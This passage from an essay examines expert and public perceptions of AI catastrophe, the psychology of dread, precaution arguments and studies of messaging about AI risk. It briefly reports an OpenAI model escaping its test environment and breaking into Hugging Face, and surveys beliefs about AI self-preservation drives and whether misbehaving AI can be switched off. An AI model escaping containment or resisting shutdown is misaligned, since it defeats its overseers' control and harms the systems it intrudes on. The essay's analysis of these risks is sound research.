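| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and they also weighed the two differently. In their overall judgments, risk had about a third of the weight of benefit, compared with about half among the public. With ratings written as fractions from −1 to 1, the equations that best fit each group's answers are:

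experts: value = −0.10 − 0.20 × risk + 0.62 × benefit

public: value = −0.04 − 0.36 × risk + 0.70 × benefit

Experts think better of AI than the public does because they consider it safer and more useful, not because they care less about its dangers. Putting the experts' average risk and benefit into the public's equation gives a value of about zero, slightly higher than the −4 the experts actually gave. So the difference between the equations explains none of their more favourable view.

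The more risk people saw in AI, the less benefit they tended to see, as the affect heuristic predicts, but this link was weaker among experts (a correlation of −0.30) than among the public (−0.64). Perhaps experts rely less on an overall feeling and more on the details of each case. But experts who thought well of AI tended to expect more of it (0.39), while the public showed almost no such link (0.04). Enthusiasm may have raised these experts' forecasts, or they may have chosen to work on AI because they already expected a lot from it.

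In Brauner and colleagues' study, the public rated AI destroying humanity, and humans losing control of AI, as more likely than the experts did. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, by contrast, the public thought a smaller AI disaster much less likely than experts did. The two studies covered different events, time limits and experts. About two thirds of Brauner and colleagues' experts worked in Germany, and the researchers found many of them through their own academic networks. A claim that experts are calmer or more worried than the public therefore means little unless we know which experts were asked and what they were judging.

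### Can we always turn it off?

One of the sharpest disagreements is about whether people could simply switch off an AI system that misbehaved. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts to rate nine statements, including one on this question. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe. The table shows average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

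| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off a misbehaving AI | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field also asked how well people knew some concepts from safety research, including scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among those who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it.

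This comparison rests on few people. Only 23% of respondents, about 26 people, knew the concept, so the 15% of them who agreed with the statement amount to about four people. Some of the 26 were probably safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample and almost all rejected the statement. If ten safety researchers knew the concept and none agreed, then four of the other 16 agreed, or 25%, and the gap shrinks from 26 points to 16. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views.

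People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. They had evidently met the idea before or worked it out themselves.

Field's survey included an experiment that bears on this more directly. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were about the dangers of advanced technology, including an extract by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly after reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. If experts doubted the danger only because they hadn't heard the arguments, we might expect Russell's to have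 changed more minds. But the texts were short, and only 87 people were left in the survey by then, so each text had about 22 readers, too few to detect a modest effect.

### Reasons to play the danger down

Someone whose savings are in an AI company's shares has a motive to believe its products are safe. People who are proud of their work may also dislike the thought that it could kill people. Familiarity could have a similar effect, since an engineer who spends her days correcting a model's silly mistakes may find it hard to fear the model.

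AI experts show little sign of an employer effect like the one in toxicology. Field's industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but they also disagreed more strongly that safety work wastes time. The 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median risk estimate of at least 5% in both industry and academia, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's lead researcher. In September 2026, some heads of AI companies were calling for slower development. Financial interest might still affect individuals, but the field isn't neatly divided into worried academics and complacent companies.

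Enthusiasm for a technology may affect forecasts more than money does. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that domain experts in the 2022 tournament expected faster AI progress than superforecasters did and were closer to the truth. Experts also expected more progress in green technology, but there they were less accurate than superforecasters. They forecast that a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 in 2024, while superforecasters said $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts may tend to expect a lot from whatever technology they study, which for AI would make both the benefits and the dangers seem closer.

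### Reasons to play it up

People who already fear AI are more likely to take up safety research. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 computer science graduates think an AI catastrophe is likely, and that half of those 100 go into AI safety, along with 2% of the other 900. Of the field's 68 recruits, 50 (74%) would then think a catastrophe is likely, compared with 10% of all the graduates, even though nobody had changed their mind or learned anything about AI.

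Surveys can go wrong in the same way if worried people are more willing to answer. To guard against this in 2023, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Of these, 15% took part, and they gave a median risk of 5%. Worried volunteers did not produce that figure, since the median was also 5% among participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

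But if researchers who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same figure as everyone else, the 5% may have little to do with expertise. Like the college graduates' percentages, it may mean little more than "unlikely".

That survey recorded opinions from three years ago. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists the results as coming soon. The published report by Grace and colleagues also shows that individual researchers had mixed views. Of those who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

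Exposure to frightening scenarios could also raise experts' estimates. A safety researcher may spend years reading and writing detailed accounts of how AI could kill everyone. By the availability heuristic, this should make that outcome seem more likely, even if none of the accounts contains new evidence. These surveys didn't measure how much of this material people had read, so the size of the effect is unknown.

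The evidence about the influence of peers is slightly better. Karger and colleagues found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts of it to be higher than they were. People who mostly talk to colleagues as worried as they are could easily make that mistake. The believers' own forecasts were also particularly extreme for the distant future, but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when they could not soon be proved wrong. That could apply to sceptics too, since four months of discussion did not change either side's views much.

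### What the two sides disagree about

Experts may also disagree because the question is hard. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tested this using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into conclusions and premises. They then compared each optimistic argument about existential risk with each pessimistic one to find the claims on which the two conflicted. If settling one disagreement would also settle another, they counted only the first as a root disagreement.

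| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often people made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| What will happen | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| What is true now | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| What is good or bad | 11.1% | 16.6% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate the pattern. According to Field, LeCun puts the risk at effectively zero and Yampolskiy at 99%. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks well-behaved AI systems will help contain dangerous ones. He points out that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that countermeasures come from learning from failure, and a catastrophe that kills everyone leaves no second chance. He also thinks permanent safety would require extremely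 complex software to run without a bug for a century or more.

These are real disagreements about AI, and evidence could narrow some of them. A sudden jump in AI's abilities, for example, would count against LeCun's view. Koçak and colleagues also cite a project in which opposing experts discussed the risk for months. Its researchers, too, traced the disagreement more to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect than to moral values, though the two sides ended almost as far apart as they began.

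But having reasons doesn't make someone free of dread, enthusiasm or self-interest. Koçak and colleagues studied the arguments people gave in public, which may not be the ones that convinced them, and make no claim about why anyone believes those arguments. Feelings can also most easily influence forecasts and claims about cause and effect, because the evidence leaves so much open. Someone who is afraid of AI may sincerely find Yampolskiy's premises more plausible than LeCun's without noticing why.

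### Why knowledge and motive don't settle it

If the experts who know most about AI safety are also the most worried, that does not show they are right. Worry may have led them to study the subject, and even if studying it made them worried, study can lead people to false beliefs. People who know the most astrological terms probably believe in astrology more than most, and that is no evidence for astrology. A sceptic could use the same kind of argument to say that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, since the most concerned respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

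Accusing someone of a motive gets us no further. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and you ask an engineer whose bonus depends on its release. She would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were dangerous. If she calls it safe, your estimate should fall only to 9.5%:

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.095

Because of her motive, her reassurance is almost no evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger. If she calls the system dangerous in spite of her bonus, your estimate should rise to about 18%. The reverse applies to a safety researcher whose grant depends on the danger being real. His alarm should raise your estimate only slightly, but his motive alone is no reason to think the danger is small.

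A record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence than either, but so far it supports neither side. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three quarters gave more than a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecast was roughly right for most of the tests of AI's ability to do AI research, so worry evidently didn't stop them from judging near-term progress well. But the 2022 tournament found no relationship between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. LeCun could accept all those test scores and still expect people to keep AI under control.

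## Is dread a mistake or a reason?

In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared its experts' views of health risks with the public's. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five concerns, but the experts didn't rank either. The experts rated indoor air pollution and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, as high risks, but the public put those last. The agency noticed that its spending seemed to follow the public's list. If dread is a mistake, that was a waste of money, and governments should discount the fear of an AI catastrophe too. If dread is a reason, estimates of deaths leave out something governments ought to consider.

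### Errors, concerns or values

In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) uses the EPA's findings to argue that when experts and ordinary people disagree about a risk, the experts are usually right. He thinks policy should mostly follow the actual risk, however people feel about it. In *The Psychology of Risk*, Slovic (2010) responds to such critics that public judgments include legitimate concerns that death counts leave out.

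Slovic points out that even a death count depends on values. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per employee. A government that needs coal might prefer the figure per ton, while a union leader might prefer the figure per employee. A simple count gives a child's death the same weight as an old person's, while a count of lost years gives the child's more. Both counts treat people who chose a risk and profited from it the same as people who had no choice.

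Sunstein doubts that such concerns explain what people fear. Slovic's team supplied the list of qualities and asked people to rate hazards on it, so people who already thought a hazard was deadly may have rated it badly on every quality. In one of Slovic's rankings of 90 hazards, smoking came 9th and marijuana 85th. Smoking doesn't seem less voluntary or less fair than marijuana use, and Sunstein suggests that people simply thought it killed more. He also suspects that "dread" is another word for fear, in which case it can't explain why people are afraid.

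Sunstein's own explanation is partly that people notice a technology's dangers and overlook its benefits. He borrows an example from Howard Margolis, another critic of Slovic. Parents in New York demanded that schools remove asbestos, although experts thought the risk was small. When the work closed the schools for weeks, the parents turned against it. With AI, people could easily make the opposite error, because they see a chatbot's benefits every day and have never seen an AI catastrophe. Sunstein thinks people made a similar error with cigarettes, whose dangers they overlooked for years.

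Sunstein and Slovic also disagree about how accurately people estimate deaths from hazards. Sunstein proposes asking people how many deaths each hazard causes. If their answers roughly match the experts', values probably explain why they and the experts disagree about risk. He thinks Slovic's data already show large errors, such as overestimating deaths from tornadoes and underestimating deaths from strokes. Slovic says people's estimates of yearly deaths are somewhat like the official ones, but that people also judge risk by other qualities. Nobody can run this test on AI catastrophe because it has no death count to compare with people's answers.

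The law professor Dan Kahan thinks Sunstein misunderstands what emotion does. In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, he argues that emotions help people perceive what a danger means for the things they value. Grief is an accurate response to the death of someone you love, and a person who felt none would fail to see what the death meant. People with different ideas of a good society therefore fear different things. After a school shooting, those who favour equality and solidarity become more afraid of guns, while those who favour hierarchy or self-reliance become more afraid of gun control, because it had stopped the staff from carrying weapons.

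If feeling were only a substitute for knowledge, it should matter less to people who know more. Kahan, Slovic and three other researchers tested this by asking people about nanotechnology. About 80% had heard little or nothing about it, but almost 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on the views of people who already knew something about nanotechnology or who received information during the study. This may mean that feeling draws on knowledge, though Kahan doesn't consider the result conclusive. A less flattering explanation is that people use what they learn to defend what they already feel. Either explanation could fit the polls on AI extinction, in which liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023 but 17 points apart by 2026, perhaps because people had first needed to learn which political side the fear was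 associated with.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) object that letting experts in cost-benefit analysis make decisions separates the law from citizens' ideas of a good society. They concede that the best defence of Sunstein may be that relying on experts keeps the law out of a divisive fight over values. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) answer that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions. But Kahan doesn't want governments to act on every fear. Some patients dread catching HIV from a surgeon while calmly accepting larger risks from the operation, and he asks whether the law should respect that fear if it expresses a prejudice.

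Kahan is right that experts have no special authority over values, but most fears also include a claim about the facts. Someone may fear AI because she hates a few companies holding so much power. She is entitled to vote on that basis whatever the experts think, but her objection gives her no reason to believe that AI is more likely to kill everyone. Sunstein says that policy should "respond to people's values, not to their errors", and he calls experts obtuse if they consider only the number of lives at stake. So he and Kahan disagree less than they seem to, and much depends on which parts of dread express values and which are errors.

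### Taking dread apart

Several of the qualities that make people dread a hazard also affect how much harm they should expect from it. A larger catastrophe kills more people, and an uncontrollable one can't be stopped once it has begun. An irreversible one goes on harming later generations, and nobody can correct the mistake that caused it. People who dread AI for these reasons are considering the right things, though they may have their facts wrong. They should be less afraid, for example, if they learn that operators can reliably shut down a dangerous system.

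Involuntary exposure and unequal benefits are matters of fairness. Sunstein finds "voluntary" too crude a word, since nobody has to fly or eat food grown with pesticides, and smokers who want to quit often can't. He would ask instead whether people know about a risk and how hard it would be for them to avoid it. By that standard, an AI catastrophe is about as involuntary as a risk can be. A farmer who has never used a computer could do nothing to avoid it, while a shareholder in an AI company might grow rich from taking the risk that endangers them both.

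Fairness can justify stricter rules for AI than for mountaineering, even if both have the same expected death toll. How much stricter the rules should be is a value judgment. When the EPA analysed limits on arsenic, it tested the effect of valuing the risk 7% more highly because exposure was involuntary and uncontrollable.

Describing a risk vividly doesn't change how harmful or fair it is. The law students were willing to pay four times as much after reading an emotional account of cancer, though they had not learned that the disease was more likely or less fair. Sunstein and Zeckhauser see similar overreactions to nuclear waste and to the toxic waste at Love Canal, according to *Reason*. A frightening film about AI likewise gives viewers no reason to raise their estimates of the risk unless it contains an argument or evidence.

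A new technology has no long accident record, so people should be less sure how dangerous it is, but its newness gives them no further reason to fear it. They should also take little comfort from older technologies. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of someone who expects AI to be safe because past innovations did no horrific harm, a kind of shortcut that the economist John Maynard Keynes thought ridiculous.

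### Counting the same deaths twice

Ines thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills 800 million people by 2100. Suppose she compares this with a disease that is certain to kill eight million people by then, one at a time. The expected death tolls are equal, but she feels the AI catastrophe deserves three times the weight. When she asks herself why, she finds she doubled the weight because so many people would die, then increased the result by half because the victims would have had no choice.

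expected deaths: 1% × 800 million = 8 million

with a premium for unfairness: 8 million × 1.5 = 12 million

with scale counted again: 12 million × 2 = 24 million

She can defend the premium for unfairness as a value judgment, but the doubling is a mistake because her estimate already includes the 800 million deaths. She would make the same mistake if her 1% already reflected a belief that nobody could stop a runaway system and she then added a premium for lack of control.

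She might have a better reason for giving scale extra weight. Slovic asks whether 50 deaths in one plane crash are equivalent to 50 deaths in separate car accidents. Ines could answer that a sudden loss of 800 million people would also destroy hospitals and food supplies. She should then add the resulting deaths to her estimate. If another 200 million people would die in the aftermath, the expected toll rises by a quarter, to 10 million, rather than doubling. Or she may believe that deaths are worse when they happen together. That view is coherent, but she would have to apply it equally to pandemics and nuclear war.

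Double-counting is mainly a danger for people who calculate an expected death toll and then add extra weight for dread. People who go by feeling may barely have taken scale into account, if numbing weakens their response to large death tolls.

### Big bang, low bar

The size of a possible harm can also justify attention when the probability is low. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in 1986, engineers warned that the cold could make its seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

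AI could endanger eight billion people, so Price wants a far stricter standard. He suggests a very crude upper limit based on the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident per 10 million flights. This limit is hard to apply because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If it applied to each new AI system, a thousand releases could bring the total risk to 1 in 10,000. But the choice of unit hardly affects the argument, because even the median superforecaster's estimate of a 0.38% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is 38,000 times as high as one in 10 million.

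Price also argues that the two sides of the debate don't need equally strong evidence. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks they turn out not to have, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. Similarly, someone who wants to set aside the risk from AI needs to be much surer than someone who wants to take it seriously. Price doesn't say the pessimists are right, and he accepts that both sides include major figures.

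Sunstein is closer to this position than his criticism of Slovic suggests. His *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports precautions against worst cases, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, which implies that too little fear can also be an error. His *Averting Catastrophe* adds that officials who lack important information may need the "maximin" rule, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context* mentions AI as a possible case in which people can't assign probabilities at all. But maximin gives little guidance when every option has a terrible worst case. Building advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and giving it up could leave people without a cure for the next pandemic.

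### The case for present harms

Price was responding to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As he quotes it, the editorial called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and said that the image of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening arguments for regulation. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, also wanted attention on today's problems instead of science fiction. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* reports the same complaint from academic ethicists.

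This objection is strongest when money is limited. If an AI system wrongly denies people benefits, officials can identify the victims, fix the system and check that the payments arrive. But they may never know whether money spent on preventing extinction achieved anything.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that global priorities should be urgent as well as important. It responds to a public statement on extinction risk signed by AI researchers and executives. It says the executives should have shut down their data centres if they believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. They kept going, which is some evidence that they didn't expect disaster soon. But an executive might also carry on because she expects her rivals to, and a danger that is decades away can still require urgent work.

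Price asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk, since decisions made now can limit the choices available later. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, the AI researchers Jan Brauner and Alan Chan argue that work on current problems could also help prevent extinction. This is plausible for measures such as requiring companies to test their systems and report failures, but less so for a rule against biased hiring software, which would do little to stop an engineered pandemic. The two kinds of risk therefore do compete to some extent for money and attention. The next section looks at the evidence on whether catastrophe stories distract people from present harms.

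The contrast between demonstrated and speculative harm has also become less sharp. The Hugging Face breach showed that an AI system can escape containment, although it came nowhere near causing mass death. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent risks but also understand the existential threat. Price could accept that, because policymakers can take a risk seriously without spending most of their time on it.

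### Must we heed every far-fetched scenario?

Price also considers an objection called Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill eight billion people by magic unless you give him $10. Even if the chance that he can do it is only one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and preventing that seems well worth $10. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, anyone with a sufficiently dreadful story could make demands on us.

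Price's reply is that we should rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. This is true of the forecasts described earlier, but it won't persuade critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who think those forecasts too unreliable to guide policy. A fuller answer has to consider what a precaution costs and whether it would work:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (value of lives at stake × share of the risk removed)

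At $10 million a life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Here are two hypothetical precautions against human extinction, with only American lives counted.

| | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the risk is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $100 million | 1% | 1 in 340,000 |
| Slower AI development | $1 trillion | 10% | 1 in 340 |

The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, would justify both, though it would only just justify slower development. The college graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would justify neither. So a person can consistently set a low bar for studying a danger and a much higher bar for drastic action.

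The case for paying the mugger fails because you have no reason to think that paying him makes anyone safer. A stranger who kills people for being paid is no less likely than one who kills them for not being paid. The cost alone wouldn't justify refusing, since $10 would be worth paying at odds of one in 340 trillion if it removed the threat. Testing an AI system before its release can reduce the risk, because a test can find a flaw that the developers then fix. Slowing development is harder to judge, because it could also give a more careless country the lead.

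### What fear and calm reveal

Some of the things that make people dread a risk are also good reasons to take it more seriously, so a frightened person isn't necessarily giving AI too much weight. Joel's worry is nine out of ten, but he puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, the same as Ines. To show that fear has misled him, we would have to find that he wants more done than the expected harm and its unfairness justify, or that a vivid story raised his estimate without giving him evidence.

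People can also want a technology they dread. Slovic and his colleagues found that the French were at least as concerned about nuclear risks as Americans were, although France got about 80% of its electricity from nuclear power. The French saw a greater need for it and had more trust in the people who ran the plants. Someone who dreads an AI catastrophe could similarly support building advanced AI if she thinks the benefits are large enough and the developers careful enough.

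Calm is no better a guide than dread. People were unafraid of radon even when their houses had dangerous levels of it. Marta, who feels little about a 20% chance of mass death, may have thought hard about what anyone could do and concluded that worrying is useless, or she may never have pictured it happening. Her calm would look the same in both cases, so we would have to ask her why she is calm.

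## Which messages about AI catastrophe inform people, and which lead them to act?

A campaigner who wanted Marta, Joel and Ines to do more about AI would have to tell each of them something different. Marta already thinks a catastrophe is more likely than the median expert does, so another warning would add little, but a good reason to act now might persuade her. Joel is frightened enough and needs evidence that governments can do something. Ines already wants action and may only need a petition to sign.

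Teaching people about a risk, worrying them, winning their support for a policy and getting them to act are separate goals, and a message can achieve one without the others. Since 2023, researchers have tested many messages about AI, mostly for whether they raised concern or willingness to act. They have seldom checked whether people came away better informed, which can make them less afraid. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% might lower that estimate after learning that the median expert puts it at 10%, even with rapid AI progress. A campaigner who counted only increases in concern would call that message a failure.

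### Do extinction headlines crowd out present harms?

Critics object that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. The *Nature* editorial and *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) both make this complaint. Hoes and Gilardi call it the distraction hypothesis and tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and half of those in the second were British.

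Three groups of participants each read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same across topics.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms.

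| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
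| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and 69 tests at the usual 5% threshold should produce three or four false positives by chance. Only one result favours the critics, the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment. It narrowly missed the corrected threshold and did not appear again in the larger third experiment.

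Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about biased software. But the critics also worry about governments, newspapers and funders, which have limited time and money. Attention can fall even when worry doesn't, as happened with climate change during the pandemic. A parliamentary committee could spend its week on AI extinction without any of its members changing their views on bias. The experiments also measured only the immediate effect of reading five headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect.

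### Jobs, children and data centres

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

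This method, called best-worst scaling, stops people from calling every message compelling. In its simplest form, a message's score is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Each question adds one "most" and one "least", so if every message appears equally often, the scores always average zero. A low score therefore means only that people preferred the other messages. Jobs could win the test if 60% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 58% after reading about extinction, or if the figures were 6% and 1%. In the first case, a campaigner could use either message. Adding a dull message about printer software would raise extinction's score without changing what anyone thinks about extinction.

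Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One mental health message, in which an AI therapist makes its user doubt what is real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average down from about zero. The extinction messages may have been poor examples too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and such weapons are one of the main routes to an AI catastrophe, so the test is stronger evidence against abstract talk of extinction than against mentioning mass death at all.

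Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers, and they wanted to find ways to mobilise the public. They have no obvious motive to play extinction down, since they regard it as a real danger. But they believed before the study that extinction was a poor theme for a message, and people who expect a message to fail may write a weaker version of it. They did keep the messages similar in length to make the comparison fairer.

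Nobody in the test signed anything, and there is some reason to doubt that the winning theme would lead people to act. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A British trial came closer to measuring behaviour. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, tested 11 arguments on 3,467 adults. Rogers (2026) reports in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Spreading Globally* that AI's effects on the environment were the strongest predictor of willingness to act, and extinction came last. On the lab's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the other scores against it, so the 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act.

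By the end of the study, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence of willingness to act than a stated intention, though it takes only a few seconds. The figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show which argument led people to sign.

Messages about jobs ranked first in the American study and well down the list in the British one. These results may not conflict, because the American study didn't test an environmental message, the kind that ranked first in Britain. Extinction ranked last in both studies, and because they used different methods in different countries, that result is more convincing than it would be from either study alone.

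The trial's results don't show why extinction came last. Rogers points out that a data centre needs a planning application and a water permit, and that elected officials can refuse it. An angry resident therefore knows whom to write to, but someone worried about extinction doesn't. The environmental argument may also have benefited from existing opposition to data centres. Rogers cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53% who opposed a nuclear power plant. If British residents feel similarly, the trial partly measured anger that people already had.

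Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action in the trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. People were also more willing to act on harms that seemed near in time. But the lab varied the arguments, not the emotions, so it can't tell whether anger made people act or people already keen to act were also angry. Nearness is also hard to separate from certainty, because nobody doubts a harm that is already happening. When the UC Merced researchers changed only the date of AI job losses, people's policy views did not change.

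The lab had some reason to expect these results. Before the trial, one of its staff had written in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that anger was the most obvious ingredient of a social movement. The lab's funding proposal on Manifund, a site where donors pay for charitable projects, lists the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders. A result that favours the environmental argument is convenient for a lab with a climate funder, though the lab registered its plan in advance, which limits how far its hopes could influence the analysis. In the proposal, the lab also warns that messages that work in a controlled setting may not mobilise anyone outside it.

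The issues that frighten people may also differ from the ones that lead them to act. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* mentions research by the same lab in which autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. If the lab had asked only about threat, campaigners might have concluded that they should talk about autonomous weapons instead of water.

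### An hour of argument

A headline or a short message can't explain why anyone expects a catastrophe. In March 2026, about 180 people went to a Harvard event on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of the 89 people who filled in surveys before and after the event.

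The median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50% to 70%, but the mean rose much less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The survey offered ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges, so a few people crossing one boundary could move the median by 20 points.

After an evening with one main speaker, estimates tended to rise more among people who had known less about the arguments beforehand. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Confidence also rose most among those who had heard only a little.

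The audience had chosen to attend, and no comparison group heard a different talk. Kestin and Soares ran the conversation and also wrote the study. Soares has a stake in the book and in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he leads and which warns about advanced AI. Both researchers acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give a higher figure after hearing the case for one, though the survey was anonymous.

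The study shows that some people found the argument persuasive, but not that they were better informed. The event moved people closer to the truth if Soares is right, but further from it if the median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is roughly right. A knowledge test would have helped, for example one asking people to state the strongest objection to his argument.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a less encouraging result, from what its writer calls a "small and scrappy poll" of Americans. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, people who read arguments for AI risk alongside counterarguments lowered their estimates of the risk more often than they raised them. Without the counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3%. The results also depended on whether people answered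 with a text box, a slider or buttons. A short text shown to people who didn't ask for it probably changes minds less than an hour with an interested audience does, and some of its measured effect comes from the answer format.

### What the Hugging Face breach added

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious happened to test two ways of making catastrophe believable, one based on authority and the other on an event. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women listened to a script and turned a dial to show their reactions from moment to moment. The groups met in two rounds, in late July and mid-August.

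The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei do. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified. Warnings of catastrophe no longer struck them as implausible fearmongering.

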